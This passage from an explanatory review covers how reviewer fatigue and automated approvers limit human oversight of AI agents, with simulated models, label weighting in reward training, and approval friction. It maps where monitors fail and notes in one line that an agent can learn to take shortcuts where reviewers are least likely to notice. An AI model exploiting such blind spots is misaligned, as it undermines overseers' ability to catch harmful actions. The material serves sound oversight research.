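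To check that their simulation was realistic, Mou and colleagues replayed the three annotators' actual answers in their original order. Accounting for drift raised the combined accuracy of the person and the program by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, compared with a program that ignored time. The smallest gain could be due to chance. These figures are better evidence than FALCON's, because real answers reflect which images people find hard. But each figure comes from a single session, and the annotators weren't responding to the program's choices. If the program had sent them fewer images, they might have tired more slowly.

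The team also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy changes over a working week. They based the changes on a study of 117,402 reports, which measured how closely trainees' drafts matched the final versions checked by senior staff. This match is only an indirect sign of accuracy. The team also exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart, and they describe the result as a stress test.

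Tracking an expert's decline helps only if it changes who should answer. An expert whose accuracy falls from 99 to 92 percent should still get every case if the AI model is right 85 percent of the time. With several experts, a program could send each case to whoever is currently most reliable, an extension that Mou's team suggests but didn't test. They also suggest occasionally handing a case to an expert the program has stopped using, to check whether they have recovered.

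Neither method transfers easily to training an agent. Both learn from items with known answers, which preference comparisons often lack. If the AI model takes over whenever the trainer is tired, the agent also learns from that model's judgment instead of the trainer's. If the model is a reward model fitted to the trainer's earlier choices, its labels add no new information about what the trainer wants. A developer would often do better to save the item until the trainer has rested, or to ask someone else.

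### How much a reviewer can check

When an agent asks for permission to act, a developer has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled how this choice could affect a reviewer who tires. The probability that the reviewer judges an action reliably is

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of reviews done, C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the rate of decline and r_min is the lowest reliability. Turan set s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60 percent of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches only 20 percent from the 65th onward.

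Turan applied the formula to 125 actions a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan had labeled dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should be blocked. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or the reviewer was too tired to catch it.

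| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, reviewing everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while reviewing only 64 percent lets through about 35. Each routine request before a dangerous one can lower the chance of catching it by 2 percentage points, so ten unnecessary requests can lower it by 20.

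This result follows from the assumed curve, and Turan didn't test it on people. If the capacity were 125, reviewing everything would let nothing through. The formula also doesn't account for rest, so a reviewer who did 60 reviews in the morning would be just as unreliable after a lunch break. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve 18 actions blocked only about 60 percent of the unnecessary ones, although 18 is well within a capacity of 25.

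The model still helps identify what to measure. If reviewers become less reliable with each request, as the formula assumes, adding requests can make an agent less safe. But if reviewers miss things mainly because they trust the agent or don't understand the request, cutting requests would help much less. Planting errors at different points in a working day could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

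### Fresh reviewers for late behavior

A developer can also change who reviews which part of an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. They also recommend training reviewers to recognize signs of fatigue, but they don't test either measure.

The code-review experiment allows a rough estimate of what rotation could achieve. Reviewers found one planted error 61 percent of the time in the first file and 36 percent in the last. Suppose two people review the same work, and whether one finds an error doesn't affect whether the other does:

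| Reading order | At least one finds an error in the first file | At least one finds an error in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at the beginning | 85% | 59% |
| One starts at each end | 75% | 75% |

Opposite orders raise the average only from 72 to 75 percent, but they remove the weak spot at the end. This matters because an agent can learn to take shortcuts wherever reviewers are least likely to notice them. But the evidence for the benefit is limited. In the trial with almost 1.2 million women, reversing the second reader's order made no measurable difference to cancer detection.

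A reviewer can read a mammogram on its own, but may not understand the last steps of an agent run without the earlier ones. Someone who started halfway through the travel-planning run would have seen a careful check of the budget and missed the earlier error in the lodging total. A fresh reviewer has to read the earlier steps, which takes time, or rely on a summary, which can leave out the same error.

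Replacing a trainer partway through a session can also make feedback inconsistent, because the new trainer hasn't seen the clumsy early agent and may judge the same action differently. Having both trainers judge some of the same recordings before the change would reveal a difference in standards, but it would use up some of the attention that the change was meant to save.

### Weighting labels by estimated attention

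If a developer can estimate how attentive a trainer was for each label, the learning algorithm can adjust for it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a constant 10 percent of answers were random, but a program can instead give each label its own attention rate, a, which is the probability that the trainer was paying attention. Labels with a low a then have little influence on the reward model. If lapses are random and the two outputs are close in quality, a label provides about a² as much information as one from a fully attentive trainer. Four labels with an attention rate of 0.5 therefore provide about as much information as one careful label.

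The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate. In the earlier pair, random lapses at an attention rate of 0.6 shrink the reward gap from its true value of 2.20 to 1.05.

| Estimated attention rate | Corrected reward gap |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 3.89 |

Underestimating attention by 0.1 makes the gap far too large, while overestimating it by 0.2 still gives a better result than no correction. A cautious developer should therefore lean toward a high estimate of attention, which corrects too little rather than too much. Even the right estimate would not remove a bias toward longer or more polished answers.

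Weighting can also discount careful annotators, since people who disagree with others or work quickly aren't necessarily careless. In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reversed almost a fifth of the majority verdicts.

If a trainer's attention falls during live training, weighting labels by attention mostly discounts those about the agent's latest behavior. The reward model then relies more on judgments of an earlier version of the agent. Weighting limits the damage from careless late labels but doesn't replace the lost information. At an attention rate of 0.5, a developer would need about four times as many late labels to make up for the lost information, and collecting them from the same tired trainer could lower the rate further.

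### Friction at approval

People can click an approval button without reading the request. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction at strategic points to make people stop and think. They argue that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgments, and that people don't easily switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A designer could therefore ask users to predict which files a command will change before showing them the agent's explanation.

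Friction slows the work that the agent is supposed to speed up. A 15-second delay on each of 200 daily requests would add 50 minutes, while delaying only the ten riskiest would add two and a half minutes. People can also get used to friction that appears on every request, as they do with repeated warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction but don't measure its effect. Related experiments suggest that changing the interface isn't always enough. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that made reviewers faster but not meaningfully more accurate. There is more direct evidence for telling people how well they are doing, which reduced the loss of sensitivity in an 18-minute watching task. Developers could do this by telling reviewers which planted errors they missed, though people in that experiment were watching for signals rather than approving an agent's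 actions.

### What automated reviewers leave for people

Developers increasingly let automated reviewers handle routine approvals. Fixed rules can allow plainly harmless commands and block plainly destructive ones, and an AI model can score many of the rest. People then judge fewer actions, but these are the ones where the right answer is least clear.

Turan measured how unclear such cases can be by having an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52). The reviewers were simulated and the actions were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't show how often people would disagree in ordinary work. But the result suggests that some disagreement about the remaining cases will come from different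 tolerances for risk, which rest won't change.

Removing routine requests from human review should make bad actions easier to catch, because they become a larger share of what people see. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad. If an automated reviewer approves 900 actions, including 4 bad ones, and sends the other 100 to a person, the share of bad actions the person reviews rises from 2 to 16 percent.

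The person never sees the four bad actions that the automated reviewer approved. To find them, someone would have to check a sample of the approved actions, of which only one in 225 is bad. This would again be a long search for rare faults, which is when people miss the most.

People may also become worse at difficult decisions if they no longer practice on easy ones. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They recommend that organizations work to preserve reviewers' skills. Having people decide some routine cases would give them practice and provide a check on the automated reviewer, but it would use some of the attention that automation had saved.
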